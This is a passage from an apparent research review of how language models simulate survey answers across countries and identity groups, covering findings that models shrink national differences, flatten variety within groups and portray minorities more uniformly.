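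Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a much larger test by Aliah Zewail and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had several OpenAI models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer survey questions measuring concern for six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity. They then compared these estimates with answers from 90,802 people in those countries. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria and Indonesia. The pattern persisted when the researchers used local languages, and appeared again with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

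In Judd and Park's terms, this is valence inaccuracy, which can widen a gap or narrow it. Suppose Americans average 3.4 on a five-point scale and Nigerians 4.0, and a model gives 3.6 and 3.7. Its estimates are too favorable for Americans and too unfavorable for Nigerians, but the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. If the real averages were swapped, the same errors would widen the gap to 1.1. The preprint *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* also reports that GPT models generally overestimate care and underestimate purity. These errors change the gaps between countries only if their size differs by country.

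One result from a test of newer models looks more like caricature. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 replies by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to personal dilemmas and compared them with World Values Survey data for ten countries. On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey data. Japan was the only country for which they were too collectivist, by 0.43 points, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes that no longer match Japanese survey answers. The models therefore moved Japan about 1.2 points towards collectivism relative to the ten-country average. This exaggerates a real difference if Japan is more collectivist than that average, and otherwise reflects an outdated one. Part of the mismatch may also come from comparing replies to dilemmas with survey answers.

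The study's largest error was for Nigeria, which the models made too individualist by 1.85 points, contrary to the usual stereotype of a collectivist society. If the survey places Nigeria on the collectivist side of the ten countries, this error brings it closer to the others, which is the pattern Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms.

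## Evidence that models make cultures too similar

Two large-scale studies from September 2026 tested whether models understate the differences between countries, as they seem to do with Nigeria. Eriksson and colleagues studied everyday norms around the world, and Wang studied attitudes in Europe. Both compared national averages directly, so they could not mistake a loss of variety within countries for a change in the gaps between them. Both found that these gaps were far smaller in the models' output than in reality.

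### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The 150 scenarios in the norms study combine 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with ten situations, such as a party or a public park. Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5 first and found that its gaps were too small. They then publicly registered the prediction that other models would make the same error, and tested three more, all of which did. The average gap ratio was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.47 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The ratio was below 1 in 83–93% of scenarios, depending on the model.

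Within a society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the real averages at 0.83–0.87 but were 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely spread. So the models exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour while shrinking the contrast between societies, which a simple tendency to avoid extreme numbers would not explain. In the average society, GPT-5.4's estimates were closer to the society's averages than the ratings of 46% of respondents, and Claude's were closer than those of 82%. But a model can do well on this comparison just by reproducing judgments that people share almost everywhere, such as how acceptable it is to eat in a restaurant.

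The models were much worse at ranking societies. Pattern accuracy averaged 0.23–0.33, and about half to two-thirds of the scenarios fell below 0.30. Accuracy varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5 averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.16 for arguing, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models.

People raise the same objection to kissing and flirting, that they are vulgar. The survey asked respondents what somebody who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem, such as that it is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better the models ranked societies, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. This link held after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies disagree about each scenario, since more disagreement makes ranking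 easier. The other two objections showed no comparable link. Fifteen behaviours are a small sample, but removing any one of them did not overturn GPT-5's result. Perhaps people write more about how cultures differ on kissing than on newspapers.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task in the language of the local questionnaire for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The table also gives the slope, which is how much a model's answers change on average for each point of real difference.

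| Model | Gap ratio, English | Gap ratio, local language | Slope, English | Slope, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Using local languages widened the gaps between cultures in every model. In GPT-5.4 and Claude, however, the slope rose far less than the gap ratio, so much of the added difference did not match real differences between cultures.

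A second test by Eriksson and colleagues, which asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, suggests a reason. GPT-5.4's gap ratio stayed between 0.26 and 0.48 when all the prompts were in the same language, but rose to 0.75 when each country's prompts were in its own language. If a model gives higher numbers in Turkish than in German whichever country it is asked about, using each country's own language will make Turkey and Germany look different for a reason unrelated to their norms. The slopes hardly changed, and the change was within the margin of error in every model. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so language could not make them look different, and no model recovered the real difference between them in either English or Arabic.

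Other changes to the prompt mattered even less. Asking how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, without mentioning survey respondents, gave gap ratios of 0.46–0.55, and using a scale from 0 to 100 gave 0.41–0.47. Since most of the real respondents were students, Eriksson and colleagues also had GPT-5 estimate the answers of university students in 54 societies. Its pattern accuracy was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

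The models' default answers were closest to their own portrayal of the United States (or, in Claude's case, Australia), but not especially close to the answers of real Americans. Of the 90 real profiles, the American one ranked between 4th and 24th closest to the default answers, depending on the model.

The evidence that models do worse on societies far from this default is weaker. Their errors were larger in less developed societies, but most of that relationship disappeared after controlling for how unusual a society's norms are and how much its ratings vary between scenarios. The models captured more of what sets a society apart in Asia, with average slopes of 0.26–0.44, than in the West (0.18–0.29) or Africa (0.18–0.33). Part of this difference may be a statistical effect, because survey noise lowers the slope most for societies whose norms are close to the world average.

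### Thirty European countries

Wang tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model took the role of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries and answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for Qwen answering in the first person.

The median correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.44, but the correlation varied widely by question. It was 0.82 for trust in the police and −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Pooling all 1,260 averages (30 countries times 42 questions) gives a correlation of 0.82, but this means little because it mostly reflects the questions' different answer scales. Questions answered from 0 to 10 have higher averages than questions answered from 1 to 4, among both real and simulated people.

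To find out where the accuracy comes from, Wang added and removed parts of the profile. With only sex, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone did equally well. The full profile of 20 facts scored lower, at 0.44. Adding political views and economic circumstances, which ought to help, tended to reduce the correlation.

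Wang then gave every respondent the wrong country. On the 29 questions whose numbers run in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The margin of error for the difference between a wrong name and no name almost reaches zero. Profiles without a country name still contain clues, such as the type of education, and a simple classifier could identify the country from them 29% of the time, against 3% by chance. This may explain why the correlation without a name was well above zero. When the name was wrong, the respondents' answers matched the named country hardly better than their real one.

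These results show that the model relies on the country's name, but they don't show what it associates with that name. It could be reproducing survey findings or national stereotypes. Wang cites Terracciano and colleagues to point out that people can agree on a nation's character without being right about it.

The reversed rankings have a simpler cause. For most questions, the prompt gave the scale as a range of numbers, such as "1-5", without defining them. On some questions, low numbers stand for agreement. A model that treats 5 as strong agreement will give the most tolerant countries the highest numbers on these questions, which reverses the ranking. Ten of the 11 questions with negative correlations had scales that run in this unexpected direction.

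Wang tested the explanation on 22 questions by labeling the two ends of each scale with words. When the scales had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. With word labels, naming the country improved the ranking on all the ordinary questions and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main analysis. Llama showed the same effect. With the full profile, the median correlation for the 22 questions rose from about 0.32 with only numbers to about 0.65 with word labels.

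The simulated gaps between countries were too small even where the order was right. The median gap ratio was 0.22 when the profile contained only the country and the basic facts, and 0.28 with the full profile. The extra facts therefore spread the countries slightly further apart but made their order less accurate. Wang also found that the simulated answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. If the real Finnish answers are higher than the Bulgarian ones, as they usually are on trust and satisfaction, these unequal errors shrink the gap between the two countries by about a point.

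A researcher with survey data from other countries would do better to average a country's neighbours than to use the model. The average gave a median correlation of 0.55. More importantly, its typical error in a country's level was 5.6% of the scale, against 18% for the model, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. It is a very crude predictor, since it ignores everything that distinguishes a country from its neighbours.

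### When nationality explains too little

Qwen's answers also varied too little within countries. The spread ratio was between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on how Wang averaged it. Dividing the gap ratio of 0.28 by the spread ratio gives 0.46 to 0.49, and squaring the result gives 0.21 to 0.24. The variance between countries, relative to the variance within them, was therefore less than a quarter of what it is among real Europeans, so country explained a smaller share of the variance in Qwen's answers.

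Suppose nationality explains 10% of the variation in real answers to a question. The real quotient of explained to unexplained variation is then 10 ÷ 90, or 0.111, and the simulated one is about 0.025, so nationality would explain only about 2.5% of the variation in the simulated answers. This figure is approximate because the ratios are averages over many questions, but chance is very unlikely to have distorted it, since each country had 685 simulated respondents.

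Qwen would score below zero on Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index, even though almost all its accuracy came from the country's name. Differences between individuals shrank in its answers, but differences between nations shrank more. A low share of variation explained by country therefore does not show that a model uses information about individuals.

### Why studies disagree about gaps

The published findings look contradictory. In Chen and colleagues' data from the World Values Survey, the models' median gap between groups was two to nearly five times its real size. In the norms study, the models' gaps between societies were about half their real size, and those between European countries were about a quarter.

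Part of the conflict disappears when we separate countries from other groups. The clearest evidence of exaggeration concerns American political parties, and Chen and colleagues' firmest results concern political views and sex. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, GPT-5-mini exaggerated the differences between detailed profiles but understated those between countries in the same set of answers. So a model may exaggerate how conservatives differ from liberals and still understate how Poles differ from Swedes.

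Chance widens the gaps between very small simulated groups, such as Chen and colleagues' national samples, so it can explain some findings of exaggeration. It can't explain Wang's result. It also can't explain the result of the norms study, because the models there estimated averages directly and correcting for noise in the human survey raised the gap ratios only slightly.

The choice of statistic also matters, and an experiment by Chae and colleagues shows how much may depend on it. They asked four open models six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries, and 50 personality questions for three countries, and calculated their divergence score. When the prompt described only "an average human being" born and living in the country, the divergence was 184–501% of the human figure. When the prompt gave detailed profiles, it was 14–59% for the same models and questions.

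These percentages look more extreme than the gaps they represent. When Chae and colleagues stretched each country's distance from the average by half in the real distributions, their score rose to 231–254%, close to 1.5² (225%). If the score works roughly like a square, 184–501% corresponds to differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times the real ones, and 14–59% to differences about 0.4 to 0.8 times the real ones.

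Even that may overstate the first result, because Chae and colleagues gave all 300 simulated people in a country the same prompt. If those people mostly gave the same answer, the score would rise even if the national averages were close. For example, if everybody in five countries answered 5 on a ten-point question and everybody in the sixth answered 6, the divergence would be 0.18, although the national averages would differ by at most one point. That is more than eight times the human average of 0.022 on the six World Values Survey questions. Wang's country-only profiles resemble Chae and colleagues' prompt and gave a gap ratio of 0.22. The two results could both be right, but we would need the averages from Chae and colleagues' simulations to be sure.

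Their second result probably has a different cause. The detailed profiles drew religion, income, education and political views from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans were as likely as simulated Germans to have any given trait. Real countries differ partly because their populations differ in these traits, and the profiles removed those differences before the models answered anything. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Wang's profiles came from real respondents and kept the differences, which may be why more detail slightly widened the gaps in that study. By the usual measures, Chae's detailed profiles also best matched each country's answers in most comparisons, so a researcher who checked only one country at a time would probably choose the method that removes most of the difference between countries.

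Wang used role-play and the norms study used estimation, and both found gaps that were too small, so the choice of method does not explain why some studies find wide gaps and others narrow ones. It may still affect the size of the error. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four large models, for 13 combinations of country and language. It asked each model to answer as a person from the country and, separately, to estimate how such a person would answer. Estimation moved all four models further from their default answers than role-play did. GPT-5.4, for example, moved 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 with estimation and 0.19 with role-play.

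The extra movement brought GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 closer to the real answers, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model starts from the same default for every country, moving further from it will usually spread the countries out. Role-play may therefore shrink the gaps between countries more than prediction does, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not measure those gaps. In Wang's study, the small Qwen model ranked countries equally well in the first and third person.

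The evidence is against the suggestion that models generally exaggerate differences on contested values, which people argue about in public, and understate differences in everyday norms, which they rarely discuss. Models also understated differences on the European questions, which include immigration and adoption by same-sex couples, and Abels and colleagues found a similar shortfall on the map of world values. Within one survey, though, topic clearly affects accuracy, as the results on kissing show.

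A model can rank countries well on trust in institutions while overstating trust in all of them, so the following two findings are compatible. Wang's correlations, which concern the order of countries, were near 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system. Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance from the real answers and found that naming the country helped with religion and gender roles but did little for institutional trust. Their study also includes countries far beyond Europe, which may be harder to rank.

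The gap ratio also depends on which societies and scenarios are included. It was 0.53–0.68 on a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios from the norms study, compared with 0.43–0.49 on the full set. This is a substantial difference for the same models and prompt, but all the ratios are still below 1.

Model size cannot explain the disagreement either. Wang's models have 7 and 8 billion parameters and those in the norms study are among the largest from their developers, yet both sets of models made countries too similar. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration in both small and large models. The ratios in the norms study are about twice Wang's, so larger models may come closer to the real gaps between countries, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

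Answer format is the hardest candidate to judge. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied whether the options were listed in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to give the option's number or its text. These superficial changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of real averages across 15 countries. Those models are now old, but in Chen and colleagues' study, reversing the options still changed 14% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the world survey and 23% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

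This is a serious problem for anyone who compares a model's default answers with national averages to see which countries' values they resemble. It matters less for measuring differences between simulated countries, which don't change if reversing the options raises every country's answers by the same amount.

Khan and colleagues also had the models answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With one prompt, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the national averages as those averages were from one another. With a prompt that software had optimised on real answers, they were 1.9 times as far. Khan and colleagues conclude that people in other countries represent a nation better than a model does. But a national average smooths out individual differences that remain in a single set of answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.3 on this scale, a real citizen's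 answers would also be roughly twice as far from the averages as the averages are from one another. The 6.1 figure is therefore much stronger evidence of failure than the 1.9 figure.

In one of their experiments, the format did create a gap between countries. They asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in 11 different countries. It favoured some nationalities over others on a four-point scale, which forced a choice, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral option. GPT-4o was giving its own preference rather than simulating anyone, but a neutral option could similarly reduce differences between countries in simulated responses if many simulated respondents choose it.

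Wang's experiment shows that the wording of a scale can reverse a ranking, but Wang reports no gap ratios for the version with words. Those ratios would show whether bare numbers also shrink the differences between countries, for instance by leading a model to answer near the middle for every country when it is unclear what each end of the scale means. Wang has published the raw answers, so other researchers can calculate the ratios without running the models again.

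## Lost variety within each simulated culture

A model could get every difference between countries right and still make the people within each country too alike. In Wang's European study, Qwen got both wrong, and its answers within a country had only about 60% of the standard deviation of real answers. Political scientists had already found too little variety in simulated American polls, which should be an easy case because there is so much English text about American opinion.

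### Good averages, narrow spread

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. The profiles included party and ideology as well as age, race and income. GPT-3.5 rated from 0 to 100 how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party.

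The simulated answers varied much less than real ones, especially about racial and religious groups. For the 11 groups that the real survey also covered, every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one. That is a lenient test, but the groups also ranked in roughly the same order as in the real survey.

Bisbee and colleagues show how this could mislead somebody planning a survey. In 2012, Americans with a party preference rated their own party 47.4 points more warmly than the other one. By 2016–2020, this difference had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In GPT-3.5's answers, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. For an 80% chance of detecting the growth, a researcher would need 129 interviews based on the real figures, but only 16 based on the simulated ones. With 16 interviews, the actual chance would be about 15%.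 The missing variety contributes slightly more to the underestimate of interviews needed than the exaggerated growth does.

Models much newer than GPT-3.5 still show this narrow spread. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the most popular option on each question drew about 46% of the answers from both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared with 30% of human answers.

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) also found low variance on each question, and a strong bias that changed at random from one question to the next. They call this combination machine bias. A model might answer like the rich on one question and like the young on another, so its errors don't consistently favour any group. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in veille-omega's *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), they write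 that social factors "only marginally make the LLM answers budge from their central tendency".

### Insiders, outsiders and models

Multiple-choice polls show little of how simulated people differ from real ones. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used open questions instead. (This is not the Wang of the European study.) The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, some participants answered as themselves, and others, who did not share it, answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity. They collected 100 answers per identity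 from each source.

One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Some asked for opinions on political topics where the groups differ most, and others were small tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive.

Wang and colleagues looked for two errors. One is misportrayal, where a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the insiders' own words. They applied six measures to each of the four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per question. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions combined, the counts out of 48 were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women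 and only 15 for White people. The small tasks did not show this effect.

For example, GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision included a remark about being unable to see the crowds at the border properly.

They think this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well be someone outside that group. For example, White Americans seldom comment on being White, but other people comment on it. If they are right, a name should work better than an identity label, because people's names often appear with what they write. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. Names helped less for White men and women.

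Missing variety can look like misportrayal, however. Suppose half the insiders answer 1 and half answer 5, outsiders who imitate them answer 2 or 4, and the model always answers 3. All three averages are 3. But the model's answers are 2 points from every insider's and only 1 point from every outsider's, so it seems to copy the outsiders when it merely lacks variety. Five of the six measures use such distances, and only one compares averages. The result for White people still holds, because it appeared in 23 of 24 comparisons, which must include the comparison of averages for at least three models. For the other groups, the counts are low enough that the distance measures alone could account for them.

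The results for the other error, flattening, are much more uniform. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less diverse answers than group members did. In Wang and colleagues' comparison using five answer categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. This comparison makes the humans look slightly more diverse than they should, because participants categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised all the models' answers, and a hundred people will use the categories less consistently than one program. The measures based on wording don't have this problem, and they also show less diversity in the models' answers.

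The models' answers about being non-binary were less varied than those of real participants. They repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. One real participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

Raising the temperature did not help much. GPT-4's answers matched human diversity on only one measure, the share of unusual words and word pairs, and only at a temperature of 1.4, where the text was turning into gibberish.

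Flattening affected nearly every identity in the study, including White men. Wang and colleagues argue that it does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that models flatten those groups more.

They also report that the models' answers differed more between identities than even the outsiders' imitations did. One of their tests compares the distances between groups with the distances within them, so uniform answers within each group would again inflate the result.

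### More variety is not always better

Answers can have a realistic spread and still be noise. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, an older study, tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that they tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When the order of the options varied at random, the answers were close to uniformly random, whatever the model's size. Uniformly random answers to the question about men as political leaders would give a spread ratio of 1.16 for Nigeria.

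Newer models have nearly the opposite problem, because their answers follow the profile too closely. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the real person behind the profile, while a simple regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 from the same facts. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for that kind of person (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did, and they left out most of the ways individuals differ from their type.

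The answers to different questions were also too closely linked. The study measures this with the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a set of answers. For 15 questions, it runs from 1, if all the answers rise and fall together, to 15, if they are unrelated. People scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. When the ratio comes from correlations between questions, as it does here, it equals

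15 ÷ (1 + 14 × average r²)

where r is the correlation between two different questions. The human score therefore implies an average r² of about 0.04, and the models' scores imply 0.13 to 0.14. In other words, one answer typically accounts for 4% of the variation in another among real people, and more than three times as much among simulated ones. These figures pool 28 countries, but the country's name contributed little to the models' answers, so most of the excess probably arises within countries.

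A likely reason is that the models rely on the same few facts. How much a person cares about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, but only 25% in the human answers, where country mattered more.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The simulated beliefs aligned too closely along one main dimension, and lesser patterns were missing. Presumably the models simulate too few people with unusual combinations of views, such as Americans who favour both gun rights and abortion rights. Holding the profile constant weakened the links between beliefs far more in the models than among people, which suggests that the profile itself links the simulated beliefs.

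Boelaert and colleagues found that social characteristics had very little effect on a model's answers, which seems to contradict the finding that profiles determine them too strongly. Part of the difference comes from what the profiles contain. In GPT-5-mini's answers, social and economic facts such as age, education and income accounted for variance equal to about 8% of the human variance, compared with 6% among people. A person's values, such as liking to follow rules, accounted for 35%, compared with 7% among people.

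The loss of variety also depends on the topic. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) measured how far answers reflect a shared cultural view. Simulated answers showed more consensus than human ones on corruption and religion, but less on happiness and well-being in countries the study treats as having a single culture. The models also showed too much consensus on science and economic values, although they were poor at identifying what people agree on in those topics.

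### More uniform stories about minorities

All these studies compare models with people. Other studies examine whether a model gives some groups less variety than others, which is closer to what psychologists study.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts about Black, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats including biographies, love stories and horror stories. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were for every pair of texts about the same group in the same format.

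Texts about minorities were more alike on average than texts about White Americans, by 0.33 standard deviations for Black Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations, and gender made no difference among White Americans. The main results held with six other measures of similarity. However, the reported precision is misleading because the analysis treats nearly 13 million pairs of texts as independent observations, even though each text appears in 499 pairs.

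In one of the most similar pairs, both stories are about a Black man who overcomes prejudice through compassion and inspires others to do the same. This makes the finding plausible, but the study doesn't compare the stories with ones written by people. If people given the same instructions also wrote about prejudice more often when the hero was Black, some of the difference would come from the task.

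Lee's follow-up, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), raises a more serious doubt. It suggests that the earlier result may partly reflect the software that compared the texts. In the follow-up, GPT-4 completed prompts with a single word or expression, so no software had to judge similarity. The study measured the chance that two completions differ, which psychologists also use to measure perceived variety in people. Across five experiments, the bias changed greatly with the situation described and with small changes in wording.

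Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, studied 30-word stories again, this time with 200 prompt templates and six models. Five models wrote more uniform stories about Black people than about White people, and five wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. One model reversed the pattern for race and another reversed it for gender. The study extends the result to other models, but Lee and Jeon again used software to compare the texts, so the doubt about how to measure uniformity remains.

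Lee and Jeon mainly asked why the bias occurs. If a model were surer of its next token (a word or piece of a word) when writing about Black people, its stories about them would be more alike. Lee and Jeon measured this uncertainty and found no difference between men and women in any model. For race, only two models showed a difference on both measures. DeepSeek V3 was slightly more certain when writing about Black people, and its stories about them were more alike. A small open model was less certain, and its stories about them were more varied. Certainty may therefore help explain the bias in particular models, but it doesn't explain the bias in general.

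This helps explain why an earlier study by Lee found that changing the temperature did not remove the bias. A model can be uncertain about which words to use without varying the content. It might write that the hero "shattered" stereotypes or that he "defied" them, but the story would be the same.

### Does the human explanation carry over?

The psychology of groups may help explain these results. People see outsiders as more alike than they are, either because they have met few of them or because they rely on a stored summary of the group. Training text contains fewer examples of some cultures than of others, so if models behave similarly, they should flatten those cultures the most.

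The human effect is small, which is a problem for this argument. In Brauer's study of four occupations, people saw only about 6% less variety in other groups than in their own, while the standard deviation of simulated answers is often at least 40% lower than that of real ones. It is also unclear whether people underestimate the real variety of outsiders at all. Models produce too little variety even for Americans.

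The two literatures also measure different things. Psychologists ask a person to describe how a group varies, not to answer a questionnaire as each of 100 members in turn. The nearest equivalent is to ask a model for the distribution of answers in a country, and the distributions Ziaei obtained from GPT-4o were too varied on average. The analogy would still hold if GPT-4o overstated variety less for Nigeria than for Sweden, but an average over countries can't show whether it did.

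Wang and colleagues have data that could show whether people also flatten other groups in role-play. They do if outsiders' imitations of a group vary less than insiders' answers. But the published comparison of diversity covers only insiders and models, and the participants' consent terms keep the human answers private.

A shortage of examples is a poor explanation for flattening in models. Small samples tend to look too uniform, but the effect fades quickly as they grow. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the standard deviation a person would typically estimate from two acquaintances is about 67% of the true one. From 20 acquaintances it is about 98%, and from 100 it is practically correct. A model would need to have learned about Nigerians from fewer than two people to get a spread ratio of 0.6 this way, and even a thinly covered country appears in far more text than that. Who the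 examples describe might matter instead, because thousands of articles that all describe the typical Nigerian teach a model little about other Nigerians.

A stored summary is a better fit, since a model doesn't look up individual documents when it answers. Wang and colleagues make a related argument about training. They say that it rewards a model for producing the likelier text and so discourages a range of answers. But the usual training score, cross-entropy, does not reward a model for always backing the favourite. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average penalty is

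−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

Suppose 60% of the answers to a question in the training text are yes, and a model predicts yes with probability p. Its average prediction loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.67, when p is 0.6, and rises to 1.23 when p is 0.95. A model that minimised this loss would say yes 60% of the time. Text prediction alone should therefore preserve whatever disagreement the text contains, and the base model in Ziaei's study did give answers that were too varied. Wang and colleagues also found too little variety in a model whose developer had removed moralising replies from its training examples, but it was not a base model.

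The least controversial step in the argument is that some cultures are scarce in the training text. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and point out that some cultures pass on more by speech than in writing. People who have never been online could still appear in what others write, but only as outsiders see them.

Evidence that models flatten thinly covered cultures the most is mixed. The most striking support is Ziaei's finding that simulated Nigerians kept only 11% of the human spread, compared with 70–87% for simulated people in Western countries. Differences in how much people vary within each country don't seem to explain why models are generally more accurate for some countries than others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* tested whether models are less accurate for countries whose social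 groups disagree more with one another, and found no consistent link.

The results on gender are harder to explain by the amount of text about each group. In all three GPT models that Lee and Jeon tested, stories were most varied for White men, followed by Black men, White women and Black women, so gender mattered more than race. Yet the gap in the amount of text is surely no wider between men and women than between White and Black Americans. Something else must contribute, perhaps the narrower range of roles that stories give to women.

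### A perceiver without an ingroup

The main objection to the analogy is that outgroup homogeneity is a difference between "us" and "them", and a model has no "us".

The equations for Brauer's data separate a belief that everybody shares, that doctors really are more varied than hairdressers (t), from the extra variety that each occupation sees in itself (d and h). The objection rules out d and h, because a model has no ingroup, but a model can still pick up t from what people write. Lee and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, citing research in which both dominant and subordinate groups saw the subordinate group as more uniform. As Brauer showed, many of those studies can't separate a shared belief from the bias of one side, but for a model the shared belief alone would be enough. On this account, its stories about minorities are uniform because the culture it learned from describes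 minorities that way.

Another reply is that the default profile, which Abels and colleagues placed among the Catholic countries of Europe, serves as the ingroup. But people know the differences among members of their ingroup well, and the default is a single set of answers with hardly any variety. Boelaert and colleagues' results also count against this reply, because a model whose position changes at random between questions has no stable place in society relative to which other groups would be foreign.

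Uneven coverage in the training text could produce the human pattern even if the model has no ingroup. A model trained on a great deal of writing by Swedes about one another, and little by Nigerians about one another, would learn more of the exceptions in Sweden, much as people know more exceptions in their own group. This explanation assumes that the effect depends on the variety of voices in the text and not simply on its volume.

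The prompt may also supply an ingroup. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told three older models to be a person who values either individualism or collectivism, then asked how far they agreed with 17 statements. The models moved towards the assigned values, but on average they moved about three times as far away from the opposing ones. Their repeated answers also became more uniform. Dong and colleagues interpret this as bias against an outgroup. But the prompt said that the person attaches "extremely more importance" to one set of values, so the models may only have been following instructions when they rejected the other. The experiment also measured attitudes to values, not how varied the models judged either side to be.

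Brauer's design would give a clearer answer. A researcher could ask a model to play a Nigerian and then a Swede, and to estimate in each role how widely answers vary in both countries. The shared belief t would affect both roles equally and cancel out, leaving d + h. A positive sum would mean that the role had given the model something like an ingroup. If the sum were zero, the model would have no ingroup, even if it described Nigerians as far more alike than Swedes in both roles.

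## What the training text teaches about other cultures

If a model portrays Nigerians as too similar to one another, or too different from Swedes, the error may come from its training text. What people write about a country is not a fair sample of what its people do and think. Writers leave out whatever seems ordinary, many of them are foreigners, and writers from the country itself seldom mention their nationality. Each of these factors could distort a model's answers even before post-training.

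### Leaving out the ordinary

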